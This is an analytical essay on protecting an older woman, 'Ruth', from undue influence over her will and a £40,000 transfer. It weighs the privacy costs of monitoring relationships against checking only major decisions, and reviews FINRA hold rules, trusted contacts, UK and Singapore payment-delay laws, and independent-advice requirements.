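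Of all the accounts, this one requires the most knowledge of the relationship. The protector would have to find out who told Ruth what, when her children's calls stopped reaching her, and whether she knew they had called. MacKenzie and colleagues quote training materials that describe undue influence as "a process, not an event", and warn that witnesses to the signing of a will can rarely explain how the will came about. The history also has no obvious starting point. Ruth may have joined her church because her husband expected it, so a protector who examines the new preference this way should be prepared to examine the old one too.

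A third approach looks at how a person responds to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed it in 1998 as an account of moral responsibility. On their view, the way a person decides must allow them to recognise reasons for acting differently and to act on at least some of them. A protector can test this by asking whether Ruth would have sent the £40,000 if her friend's flat had been safe, or whether she would keep the will if her son offered to do the shopping. The contented Ruth would probably have kept the money if nobody had needed it.

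The parents' experts in *Katz* in effect claimed that the five members failed such a test, because they gave stock answers and were unwilling to make comparisons. But loyal spouses and firm believers of every kind also refuse to treat some commitments as negotiable. Coerced people, meanwhile, can pass the test. The frightened Ruth responds sensibly to the risk of losing the only person who helps her, just as a robbed man responds sensibly to a gun. The protector therefore has to find out which reasons she is acting on and whether her friend created them.

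No single observation decides between these accounts, but a protector can make several that bear on them.

| What to observe | Account it bears on | Facts needed about the relationship | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given in private | Endorsement, response to reasons | Who gains from the decision | She may sincerely repeat a false story |
| Stability over time | Endorsement | None | Steady pressure also produces steady choices |
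| Knowledge of the alternatives | History, response to reasons | What the other person has told her | She may know her options and still be afraid |
| Persistence when the other person is absent | Endorsement, history | How often they are together, and what she depends on them for | Someone else's pressure may fill the gap |

Stability is the easiest of these to check, but *Kaufmann* shows that it is not decisive. Weiss could point to years of consistent wills as proof of what Kaufmann wanted, but the relatives could reply that Weiss had dominated him throughout. Regret is not decisive either, since people often regret choices that were entirely their own.

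Absence seems more informative because it removes the suspected cause, but a protector who takes someone away from one influence may be handing her to another. Leslie Brown, one of the five converts, had left the group and returned after four days of reflection, which counts in favour of her choice. She gave it up after the court had placed her in her parents' control, but neither setting was neutral. In Ruth's case, somebody else would also have to do her shopping. If she then changed her mind, she might have escaped from fear, or she might just have stopped feeling grateful.

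Finding out whether Ruth knows her alternatives seems the most useful first step in telling the two Ruths apart. The frightened Ruth is wrong about something the protector can check. It could ask her what she thinks her children intend and, with her permission, ask them. It could also make sure she knows that she can revoke the will and that other people can drive her to appointments. If she hears all this in private and still wants the same will, planted beliefs are a less likely explanation, though fear of being left could still explain her choice.

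She may also decline to discuss any of it, either because she wants privacy or because she fears her friend. Her silence looks the same in both cases, so a protector should not count it as evidence of influence.

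## How much privacy does checking decisions save?

Ruth may refuse to explain her will simply because she considers it private. A protector that respects her refusal may still know a lot about her, since it needed some information before deciding to ask. How much it knows depends on how the check is designed, and some checks on decisions involve nearly as much watching as monitoring relationships does.

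### What makes a check intrusive?

Six questions help to compare one check with another:

- What does the protector record?
- How many people does the record cover?
- How continuously does the protector collect it?
- Who sees it?
- How long does the protector keep it?
- What can somebody infer from it?

Inference is the hardest of these to judge, because harmless-looking data can reveal private facts. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) gave 465 people an app that asked for access to their contacts, calendar, location and photos. The app passed data from the sources they allowed to language models. It uploaded at most ten photos per person, and the researchers kept only names, area codes and organisations from each address book. Even an organisation can expose a relationship, for instance when someone has entered a dating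 app as the organisation for a date. The models often made accurate and invasive inferences about the participants and about people in their social circles.

Records may also be seen by people who were never supposed to see them. InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026) reports on a March 2026 letter in which a trade group for securities firms warned American regulators against gathering investors' personal and financial data in central databases to fight elder fraud, because a single breach could expose all of it. The group's members have their own reasons to want lighter duties, but the point about breaches does not depend on their motives.

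### Friends and relatives who never agreed

Suppose a protector monitors the relationships of 10,000 people, each in regular contact with 20 others. It would keep records on 200,000 people who never signed up, or fewer if their circles overlap. In the earlier two-stage example, the decision trigger led to questions about 357 people. If each inquiry looked at one beneficiary, the inquiries would reach about 357 people who never signed up.

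A camera installed to check on one person can easily record others. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* studied families caring for someone with mild cognitive impairment. One participant said a camera meant to stop his father from getting lost also captured the living room and recorded the whole family's daily life. Another had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable, as her son, when it showed her changing clothes.

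Visitors are in an even weaker position because they may not know a device is there. Marky, Gerber and colleagues (2022), in *You offer privacy like you offer tea*, warn that connected devices in a home can pose considerable privacy risks to guests. Ruth's consent to a microphone in her kitchen does not cover the sister who comes to talk about her divorce.

### How people behave under observation

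Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged their use of computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. According to Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the surveillance annoyed, worried or angered all but one of the twelve participants. Their reactions levelled off after about three months, which the researchers attribute to changes in behaviour. Almost everyone hid activities from the sensors or moved them out of the home. One household quit at six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable.

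The researchers had not expected computer logging to disturb people as much as cameras did. Much of the participants' social life went through their computers, so the logs intruded on their conversations. The surveillance did not cause harm comparable to depression. Twelve volunteers recruited through an internet advertisement cannot represent the public, but people who volunteer to be filmed probably mind it less than most, so the study may understate how much surveillance disturbs people.

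Monitoring can also leave the watcher less informed. *I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents over three years. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about their lives a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' greater secrecy partly explained the link. The study was observational and Ruth is an adult, but the same thing could plausibly happen between her and a daughter who checks her phone.

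People may also avoid looking things up. Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, found that traffic to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the fall in average monthly views of terrorism-related articles at about 19.5%, although a general decline in Wikipedia traffic might account for some of it. If Ruth reacted similarly, she might hesitate to use a tablet her children monitor to search for advice about a frightening carer.

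Observation can improve behaviour too. *Big brother*, a psychology paper, summarises experiments in which people who thought someone was watching gave and shared more, and stole and cheated less, perhaps to protect their reputations. A monitored friend might therefore treat Ruth better. But Ruth might also give more to causes her observers approve of, in which case the protector would itself be putting some pressure on her decisions.

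### What a record of payments reveals

A protector that looks only at payments does not need microphones or address books. But it needs Ruth's payment history to know what is normal for her, and that history contains much of what relationship monitoring would find. Her standing order names her church, and a weekly restaurant bill for two suggests a companion. Trendl and colleagues worked with 411 million card payments, and the bank's software had sorted 98% of them into 464 categories, including dental treatment, care services and medical charities.

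Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, measured what shopping reveals about 4,248 American customers. Their models used only whether a person had bought anything in each of 1,619 categories, not how often or how much. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random person who has some attribute above a random person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

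The models scored about 0.9 for gender but only 0.61 for diabetes, partly because the survey asked whether anyone in the household had the disease. Among people who lived alone and did not share their account, the diabetes score rose to 0.82. Many older people live alone, so their records may reveal more than most people's. A model that scores 0.82 still gets many individuals wrong. A bank also normally sees only the shop and the total, not the items.

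Discarding data would hide people's health better than their gender. With a random 15% of the product categories, the models still scored above 0.8 for gender, but the diabetes score was still rising when the last categories were added.

Removing Ruth's name from the record might not hide her either. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) analysed three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only a code for each person and the shop, day and price of each purchase. Someone looking for a man called Scott might know that he went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on 24 September. If only one person in the data made both visits, that person is Scott, and the searcher can see all his other recorded purchases.

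The researchers picked a few purchases at random from a cardholder's record and counted how many people in the data matched all of them. Four purchases, each known only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

De Montjoye and colleagues then blurred the data. They grouped shops into areas of 350 shops each, replaced each date with a 15-day window and kept only rough prices. Four purchases were now enough to identify fewer than 15% of people, but ten were enough to identify more than 80%. Blurring therefore makes it harder to identify Ruth from a few purchases, but barely helps if someone knows about many of them.

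Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argue that the 90% figure is probably too high. The 1.1 million cardholders were probably only part of the country's population, so a person who is unique in the data may have a match outside it. An outsider also has to connect the unique record to a name. Sánchez and colleagues recommend k-anonymity, a standard that groups records until at least k of them look identical on every detail an outsider might know. The outsider then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one.

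These objections matter most when the searcher is a stranger, but the people most likely to look Ruth up are relatives and neighbours, who already know her name and where she had lunch. K-anonymity could help a bank study thousands of customers before it chooses its triggers. It cannot hide Ruth's identity from her own protector, which has to identify her record to compare her £40,000 transfer with what she has done before.

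### Four designs

The table compares four ways to protect Ruth.

| | Continuous relationship monitoring | The same monitoring, processed on her own device | Continuous baseline of payments | Check on a short list of large or irreversible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Calls, messages, visits, perhaps speech | The same | Every payment and gift | Wills, house sales, very large transfers |
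| People covered | Ruth and everyone in touch with her | The same | Ruth and everyone she pays | Ruth and whoever gains |
| Frequency | All day | All day | Every payment | A few times in a decade |
| Who sees it | The provider and perhaps her family | Ruth and anyone who can open the device | The bank or other protector | Whoever handles the decision |
| Time kept | Months or years | Months, to show a change in her contacts | Years | Until the inquiry ends |
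| Possible inferences | Friendships, quarrels, love affairs, health, faith | The same | Health, faith, habits, some relationships | The decision and the beneficiary's role |
| Likely misses | Influence out of the sensors' range | The same, and cases where she ignores the alert | Isolation before money moves | Small or slow gifts, blocked decisions, most value reversals |

Phone scam detection shows that processing on the device is practical. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, software on the phone analyses possible scam calls without storing audio or transcripts or sending them to Google. The phone beeps every few minutes to let the other caller know that the feature is on. Google's *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* says the feature works on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries.

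The same method would be harder to use against undue influence. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* explains that the feature is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. This keeps Ruth's calls with her friends private, but the software would also never check calls with the friend who is frightening her. A single call can reveal a scam, but isolation shows up as a change over months, so a device would have to keep a history of who called in order to detect it. The friend could read that history if they can unlock her phone.

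Processing can also move off the device later. Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026) describes a new opt-in setting that uses cloud-based models to assess messages from unknown senders. Google says that nobody, including Google, can read the data in the cloud. Even if that is true, users who opt in have to trust a remote system as well as their own phone.

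Most of the privacy gain comes from checking only a short list of major decisions. As an invented example, suppose Ruth has ten calls, messages or visits a day and makes 200 payments a year. Relationship monitoring adds 3,650 entries to her record each year, whether a company's server or her own phone does the processing. A payment baseline adds 200, plus whatever history the protector needs to begin with. A short list that includes wills and transfers above £10,000 adds two in the year of her new will, and none in most years. The number of entries is a crude measure of privacy, because one visit to a cancer clinic can reveal more than a hundred trips to the supermarket. But two entries are too few to show the routines that reveal Ruth's health, faith and friendships.

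The claim that checking decisions is far less intrusive than monitoring relationships holds for the short list, but only partly for a continuous baseline. A baseline leaves Ruth's conversations unmonitored and can let an ordinary payment through without questioning her. With the short list, some people will have to answer questions about ordinary house sales that a baseline might have let through.

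Checking only the decisions on the short list also misses some undue influence. The slowly growing gifts described earlier would bring Ruth's friend about £16,100 in three years, but every payment would be under £1,000, so none would trigger a limit of £10,000 per payment.

A protector could recover part of this loss by keeping only a running total for each private individual Ruth pays, and discarding the dates and all records of her shopping. With the same £10,000 limit, the total would raise a flag in month 28, when the friend would have received £10,400. The cumulative-sum test, which needs a baseline, raised a flag in month 10, when the friend would have received about £2,500. The extra privacy would therefore cost Ruth roughly £7,900 in this case, and she might reasonably accept or refuse that.

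### Principles for choosing a design

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This rule, called data minimisation, makes the short list easier to justify for a large transfer, because a bank does not need Ruth's pharmacy bills to ask whether she really wants to send £40,000. To collect a full baseline, the bank needs a purpose the short list cannot serve, such as detecting gifts made gradually. The regulation largely exempts purely personal activity, so it restricts a bank or a software company much more than a daughter.

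The wider principle of proportionality in European law requires that a measure can achieve its aim, that nothing less intrusive would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the burden. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to an anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that publishing a partner's name went further than necessary, and that the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. A list of the people Ruth pays could also indirectly reveal sensitive information. Proportionality also depends on how many extra victims a more intrusive check would find, and no one has measured that for undue influence.

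The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in 2004, which she calls contextual integrity. On her account, privacy requires information to move in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it, not to stay secret. To apply the test, one asks who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. Ruth's bank learns about her church donations so that it can pay them. If it also used them to judge whether she had lost her faith, it would break those terms even if no data left the bank. Asking her at the counter about a very large transfer fits much better with what customers expect.

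Nissenbaum treats a break with custom as a warning sign, but accepts the new practice if it serves the setting's purposes better. This exception matters because some customs should be broken. The belief that outsiders should stay out of family affairs, for example, has protected many abusers.

American constitutional law also recognises a freedom of intimate association. In *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects the choice to enter and maintain close relationships from undue intrusion by the state. The Court considered how small and selective a group is and how far it keeps others out, and found that the Jaycees, a large civic organisation, did not qualify. A friendship like Ruth's is small, selective and closed to others. The right limits governments, not banks or apps, but the reason for it applies more widely. A friendship consists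 partly of what two people will tell only each other, and they may stop confiding once a third party is listening.

### When watching may protect freedom

So far the comparison has assumed that nobody monitors Ruth unless a protector does. In the frightening version of her story, the friend already monitors her and decides who can reach her. A monitor that detected unanswered calls from her family might restore more privacy than it took, and could do so before she signed anything. Checking only the short list of decisions would leave her alone with the friend until the will or the £40,000 came up.

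English law supports part of this argument. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a council alleged that a man living with his elderly parents controlled who could visit them and was pressing his father to sign over the house. The Court of Appeal held that judges can protect adults who have mental capacity but cannot decide freely because of coercion, in order to restore their autonomy. But the council acted on a specific concern, so the case does not justify monitoring every parent who lives with a son.

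Some people also want to be monitored. In *Sometimes it feels like thinking in syrup*, people with young-onset dementia said they would rather give up some privacy to a GPS tracker than risk the humiliation of getting lost. They saw no ethical problem in tracking, but could not understand why they had no choice about it. A tracker also records much less about its wearer's relationships than about her location.

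Relatives may be poor judges of what an older person would accept. Berridge (2019), in *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and ten of their adult children about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras. The children liked every technology more than their mothers did, and underestimated how well their mothers could understand the technologies. A relative may also be the person exerting the influence, and a son who controls his mother's cameras can learn when she speaks to a solicitor.

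Advance consent would let Ruth decide before anyone has undue influence over her. But *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, which describes a planning tool for such decisions, cites research showing that older adults find it hard to imagine what being monitored will be like. The Finnish household that quit at six months had volunteered. Ruth's consent also would not cover her friends, so they would still need to be notified, just as the scam detector's beep notifies the other caller.

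It is easier for people to understand what they are consenting to when the request is narrow. Ruth could write that somebody should visit if her daughter has been unable to speak to her alone for a month. A protector needs one fact about one relationship to follow that instruction, and her daughter can supply it.

A person who has agreed to monitoring should be able to withdraw her consent, although a friend who can make her sign a will can also make her withdraw it. The protector could continue monitoring until she confirms the withdrawal in private, but if she meant it, she would be monitored for a few more days against her wishes.

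## What should happen after a decision is flagged?

A flag does not harm Ruth until somebody acts on it. If the bank rings her about the £40,000 and she explains it, a false alarm takes ten minutes of her time. If the bank freezes her savings for months, her friend may lose the flat the money was meant to save, and Ruth may struggle to pay her own bills.

In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the trigger flagged 60 people who were influenced and 297 who were not. By this rough estimate, responding to every flag is worthwhile only if the response does about five times as much good in a true case as harm in a false one (297 ÷ 60). A phone call should easily meet that standard, but a long freeze may not. The inquiry left 48 true cases and 30 false ones, so a response at that stage could be worthwhile even if it did somewhat less good in a true case than harm in a false one. Heavy responses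 should therefore wait until after the inquiry.

### From a question to a refusal

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Response | Burden on someone acting freely | Effect for someone under influence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A few minutes and some irritation | Can reveal coaching or a false belief |
| Warning | Slight, unless she gets one with every payment | Helps if she has been deceived, much less if she is afraid |
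| Delay | A late payment or a missed sale | Defeats a false deadline |
| Independent advice | A fee, an appointment and disclosure to a stranger | Gives her a private conversation and a list of alternatives |
| Call to a trusted contact | Someone she knows learns about her affairs | Brings in a person who can visit, but may alert the influencer |
| Report to the authorities | Officials open a file on her and her friend | Brings in people with powers to investigate |
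| Refusal | She can't carry out her decision | Protects the money but not her |

The order varies from person to person. Ruth has told nobody why she made her gift, and she might prefer a week's delay to a call to her daughter. The length of a delay matters more than its place in the table, as the American rules for brokerage firms show.

### How long can an American firm hold a payment?

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for American brokerage firms. Its Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold on a trade or on a payment out of an account if the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Its definition of exploitation includes getting control of a person's money through undue influence, so it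 would cover Ruth, who is 78, if she had an American brokerage account.

A hold can last longer as more people look into the concern:

1. A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer at the firm places the hold, which can last 15 business days. Within two business days, the firm must tell everyone authorised to use the account, and the trusted contact, why it has done so. It can leave out anyone it believes is involved in the exploitation.
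2. If the firm's own review supports the concern, the hold can continue until day 25.
3. If the firm has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another competent agency or a court, and still believes that exploitation is taking place, it can add 30 business days. The total is then 55, or eleven weeks.
4. A state agency can ask for more time, and a telephone call is enough.

At first, Rule 2165 let firms hold only payments out of an account, for up to 25 business days. The SEC approved holds on trades and an extra 30 days in January 2022, in its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022). In *FINRA Amends Rule Protecting Seniors From Financial Exploitation* (2022), the law firm Cadwalader asked whether a firm is liable to its customer if it blocks a trade that would have made money.

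In January 2026, FINRA proposed three further extensions of 30 business days each, which would raise the maximum hold to 145 business days, or 29 weeks. The main reason given in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* is that investigations are slow. The association that represents Adult Protective Services told FINRA that investigations into any kind of abuse last about 55 business days on average, and that financial cases are often the most complex and can stay open for more than a year. If a hold ends before the investigation does, the money may leave the account before anyone has established what happened.

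The firm can use each extension only if it has followed up with the authority, received no reply about the case, and still holds its reasonable belief. An automatic acknowledgement does not count as a reply. An authority can already get more time by asking, so the new extensions would matter only when it doesn't reply. Ruth could then wait 29 weeks because of a suspicion that nobody outside the firm had examined.

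The evidence for the longer limit is thin. FINRA's economic assessment doesn't include the number of holds or how many turned out to be justified. It relies on a 2020 survey of firms, in which 53% of respondents said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Of those with slower matters, 35% said these took 26 to 50 business days on average, and 59% said 51 to 100. But these are shares of firms, so a firm with one slow case counts as much as a firm with fifty. FINRA itself says the data suggest that most matters end within the present limit. It also says it cannot estimate the cost of holds to customers, such as missed investments.

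The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), whose American members are the state securities regulators, has also described the harm that holds can cause. NASAA (2026) cited comments from 2015 about older people whose cheques bounced while a firm held their money, and who split their pills or stopped taking them. It asked FINRA to publish data supporting the extension or state what else it is based on. It also wanted examples of what justifies a "reasonable belief", because firms might otherwise treat any large or odd transaction as enough.

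The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors against brokerage firms, called 145 days "way too long" for a hold. According to PIABA (2026), firms have frozen accounts for more than 55 days on unreasonable suspicions, without permission from a regulator or court. The association also thinks firms act too rarely. Rule 2165 allows holds but doesn't require them, and the association wants firms to be required to place a hold or take another reasonable step when they believe a customer is being exploited. These positions are compatible because a rule could require firms to act quickly and still limit how long they can freeze an account.

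The American Securities Association, the trade group that warned about central databases, also considers 145 days excessive in many cases. InvestmentNews reported that it suggested partial holds and limits on trading, so that customers keep access to the rest of their money. FINRA's proposals would partly achieve this by allowing a firm to restrict a whole account only if it had a way to let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. That would prevent the worst harm to someone who needs medicine, but it wouldn't help someone whose only urgent payment is the one on hold.

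### A short delay for everyone

FINRA also proposed a new Rule 2166, under which firms could delay a payment or trade by a customer of any age if they reasonably believed somebody was defrauding her. The January notice set the limit at five business days. During that time the firm would try to talk to the customer without the suspected fraudster present and persuade her not to go ahead.

FINRA cites research to support this. In one experiment, people who had been made excited or angry were more willing to buy falsely advertised goods. In a survey of 1,375 people who had reported scams, those who had already heard of a type of scam were less likely to lose money to it. A pause gives strong feelings time to fade and the firm time to explain the scam. It would help the frightened Ruth less, because she would be just as dependent on her friend a week later.

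In January, FINRA considered ten days but chose five, because a longer wait could cost investors more and interfere more with their choices. The version it filed with the SEC on 13 August allows ten business days and keeps the 145-day maximum for older and impaired customers (FINRA, 2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) reports that firms and advocacy groups had asked for more time, and that FINRA argues in the filing that ten days give firms more chance to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps meet her in person. But the investors' lawyers said ten days was too long, and the American Securities Association preferred five, with one or two short extensions if law enforcement asked for them.

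When someone else answers the customer's telephone, a delay of a few days is worthwhile if it gives the firm a chance to meet the customer in person. But the January notice defined fraud as a deceptive scheme that leads to a request based on false or misleading information. The friend's stories about Ruth's children might fit that definition, but the friend's hints about leaving would not, because they may be true. For pressure without lies, firms would have to use Rule 2165, which does not protect a healthy customer of 50.

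Some investors object to any such power. Yon (2026), in *Comments on Regulatory Notice 26-02 (Proposed Rule Revisions)*, feared "unjustified interference" in the name of protection. The SEC does not appear to have decided yet on the new rule or the longer holds. FINRA's *Notices*, its running list of rule changes, shows neither as adopted through November 2026. The SEC took more than seven months to approve the previous amendments, and a similar wait would put its decision around March 2027.

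### Can the trusted contact be trusted?

A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance for the firm to consult if a concern arises. The contact has no power over the account. FINRA Rule 4512 requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the contact's name when a customer of any age opens an account.

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a contact and 53% said they had not. Of those who had not, 81% did not recall being asked, and 49% were willing to name one. If all the willing investors did so, about 68% of investors would have a contact. Asking more people therefore looks like the most obvious improvement.

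FINRA would also let firms call the person an "emergency contact", which customers may find more familiar, and let one choice cover all of a customer's accounts. NASAA worries that customers will think "emergency" means a medical emergency. Ruth may want her neighbour called to the hospital but not told about her money. NASAA would also have firms ask customers to confirm their choice every year. Even a well-chosen contact can't help if the firm never calls them, and PIABA says that firms too often collect a name and then fail to use it.

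The contact may also be the influencer. Adult children are among the people customers are most likely to name, and they were also the most common suspects in the thefts by trusted people that American banks reported. FINRA's exception for contacts who seem to be involved helps only if the firm already suspects the right person. If Ruth named her new friend as her contact last month, the bank's call would warn the friend that the bank was asking questions.

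NASAA suggests that FINRA consider a second contact, in case the first is unavailable or compromised. It would help if the two contacts were independent of each other and neither stood to gain from the decision. If Ruth replaced her daughter with her friend as her contact a week before the transfer, the bank has reason to ask about that change too. The daughter also has a financial interest, since money given to the friend may reduce her inheritance. A bank can reduce the risk from either contact by asking for facts, such as whether she has been able to speak to Ruth alone, without mentioning the £40,000.

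### When the customer won't believe the warning

A short delay achieves little if the customer is certain that the bank is wrong. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a woman sent £700,000 abroad because fraudsters had convinced her that she was helping investigators protect it. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's own clear instructions promptly, and that Barclays had no general duty to question whether her instructions were wise.

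Banks in the United Kingdom must normally deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, they have been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day after the instruction if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids that, and must cover any resulting interest or charges. That last duty answers part of Cadwalader's question about liability, and gives banks a reason not to delay payments lightly.

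Singapore goes much further. Under its Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict the accounts of anyone they reasonably believe is about to send money to a scammer. The government intended these orders as a last resort for people whom the police, the bank and relatives have failed to convince. An order stops transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The person can ask for money for living expenses and can appeal, but the appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police, who heads the force that made the order.

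FINRA's proposed maximum would be longer still, at 29 weeks (203 days). However, a brokerage firm's hold affects only the customer's account at that firm, while a Singaporean order can cover her accounts at several banks.

The case for Singapore's power is strongest when the victim's belief is plainly false. If a caller claims to be a government official, the police can check that no such official exists, even if the victim still believes the caller. A delay would only postpone the loss, because she would send the money once the delay ended. With undue influence, there may be no such fact to check. Ruth's friend is real and does need a flat, and the dispute is about why Ruth wants to help. An official who overruled her would be relying on his own judgement of the friendship. Singapore's law also covers only scams that work mainly by telephone or online, so it would probably not apply to a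 friend who asks Ruth in person.

### What must independent advice cover?

Advice leaves the decision with the person who will bear its consequences. English law's most detailed rules on advice come from *Etridge*, the case about wives who guaranteed their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls extended the rules to anyone whose relationship with the debtor is not commercial, such as a parent, a friend or an unmarried partner. A bank that makes a joint loan to a couple does not have to inquire unless it knows that the money is really for one of them.

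Once a bank has to inquire, it must take these steps before it relies on the guarantee:

- It writes to the wife herself, explains that it will need a solicitor's written confirmation, and says that the purpose is to prevent her from disputing the guarantee later. It then waits for her to choose a solicitor.
- It gives the solicitor the financial facts, including the purpose of the loan, its amount and terms, and what the husband already owes. The husband must agree to this. If he refuses, the transaction cannot go ahead.
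- If it suspects that he has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it tells the solicitor why.
- It gets the solicitor's written confirmation that he has explained the documents and their practical effect to her.

The solicitor has to meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and use plain language. He must explain what she is signing and that she could lose her home or become bankrupt. He must go through the size of the debt, whether the bank could increase it without asking her, and what else the couple could use to repay it. He must tell her that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone. He then asks whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate better terms first. He may send the bank his confirmation only if she agrees.

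If he thinks the guarantee is a bad idea, he should tell her so and explain why, but she may still sign it. He should refuse to act further only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

These rules divide the work sensibly between the bank and the solicitor. The bank learns only that the wife met her solicitor and that the meeting covered what it should. It does not question the marriage, and what she tells her solicitor stays between them.

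But the bank mainly needs the letter, so the advice can become a formality. If the solicitor rushes through the meeting, the bank can usually still enforce the guarantee, and the wife has to sue the solicitor. The judges also let one solicitor advise both husband and wife if he sees no conflict between his duties to them, because they thought requiring a second lawyer would cost couples too much. Even good advice doesn't guarantee a free decision. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter it under another's undue influence.

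California's certificate of independent review is meant to close that gap. Under section 21384 of the Probate Code, the state's presumption against gifts to will drafters and certain carers does not apply if an independent lawyer has reviewed the document and signed a certificate. The lawyer must have no personal, professional or financial relationship with the beneficiary. The lawyer who drafted Rose Lakatosh's will was the main beneficiary's second cousin, so this requirement would probably have ruled that lawyer out.

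The lawyer must counsel the giver with no heir or proposed beneficiary in the room. They discuss the gift's consequences, including its effect on her heirs and on anyone who benefited under an earlier will. The lawyer must also try to find out whether the gift results from fraud or undue influence, and must state in the certificate that it does not. This is much more than an English solicitor must confirm in an *Etridge* case, which is only that he has explained the transaction. A challenger can still try to prove undue influence, but cannot rely on the presumption.

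A lawyer will find it hard to judge undue influence in one meeting. The lawyer hears only the giver's account, and may have no reason to doubt her if she sincerely repeats a false story about her children. A careful lawyer might refuse to sign in honest cases, and a careless one might sign after twenty minutes. A private meeting is only a minimum safeguard. Gregoria C de Baca had one with her lawyer, and the court still found undue influence.

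### Ruth's transfer, step by step

These rules suggest a sequence of questions for Ruth. The sequence has not been tested, and its order is a matter of judgement. Nobody asks about her friendship until a decision is flagged, and each later question depends on the previous answer.

Suppose Ruth tells her bank on Monday to send the £40,000. The size of the payment and the new recipient trigger a check. An employee asks her, as they would any customer sending that much, what the money is for and whether anyone has told her to keep it secret or coached her on what to say. If Ruth answers that a friend is about to lose a flat, and nothing else seems wrong, the bank has no reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty, because a large gift to a new friend is not enough. The money should then arrive by the end of Tuesday.

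In the frightening version of events, the employee calls back with another question, and the friend answers, says Ruth is asleep, and demands to know why the money hasn't arrived. Someone independent should now take over, which rules out the friend, Ruth's children, and ideally the employee who raised the flag, who may want to be proved right. A brokerage firm that charges a percentage of the assets it holds also has a conflict of interest, because it earns slightly more while the money stays in the account.

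The independent person asks Ruth to come to the branch, and sees her alone. The questions go from the least private to the most:

1. What is the friend's role? Does she care for Ruth, advise her or hold a power of attorney?
2. Who suggested £40,000, and who set the deadline? Is it a gift or a loan?
3. How much will Ruth have left, and does she know that she probably can't get the money back?
4. What does she think will happen if she says no? Who would do her shopping?
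5. What does she think her children intend, and who told her?

The questions stop as soon as the answers give an ordinary explanation for the payment. The contented Ruth might answer two and say that the rest is none of the bank's business. Her refusal should not count against her. The frightened Ruth may say at the fourth question that she would be left on her own. That doesn't prove undue influence, but it lets the bank offer more than a yes or no. It can tell her about other people who could help with shopping and lifts, or suggest paying the friend's landlord a month's rent directly while she thinks about the rest. With her permission, it can ring her daughter.

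If the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty, it can keep the hold in place until the end of Friday. The deadline protects Ruth from an inquiry that drags on. It also makes the bank arrange to see her soon, which a hold of several months would not.

By Friday, Ruth can insist on the payment. She should do so alone, in her own words, after hearing the bank's concerns and her other options. The bank then pays. Lord Nicholls took the same position on solicitors, with the same drawback. A frightened person can insist as firmly as a contented one, so the £40,000 may go to someone who bullied Ruth into sending it.

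A note of the meeting might help Ruth recover the money later, but it could also hurt her. The friend's lawyer would point out that she had heard every warning in private and still gone ahead. The note should therefore record what she said about her fears as well as what she decided.

The right to insist needs an exception for serious evidence, such as a threat Ruth reports or an injury somebody sees. In such cases, the bank should tell the police or the local council's adult safeguarding team, which looks into the abuse of adults with care needs. The council can also go to court, as one council did over the son accused of controlling his parents' visitors. A body that can also hear the friend's side is much better placed than a bank to keep Ruth from her money for longer than a week.

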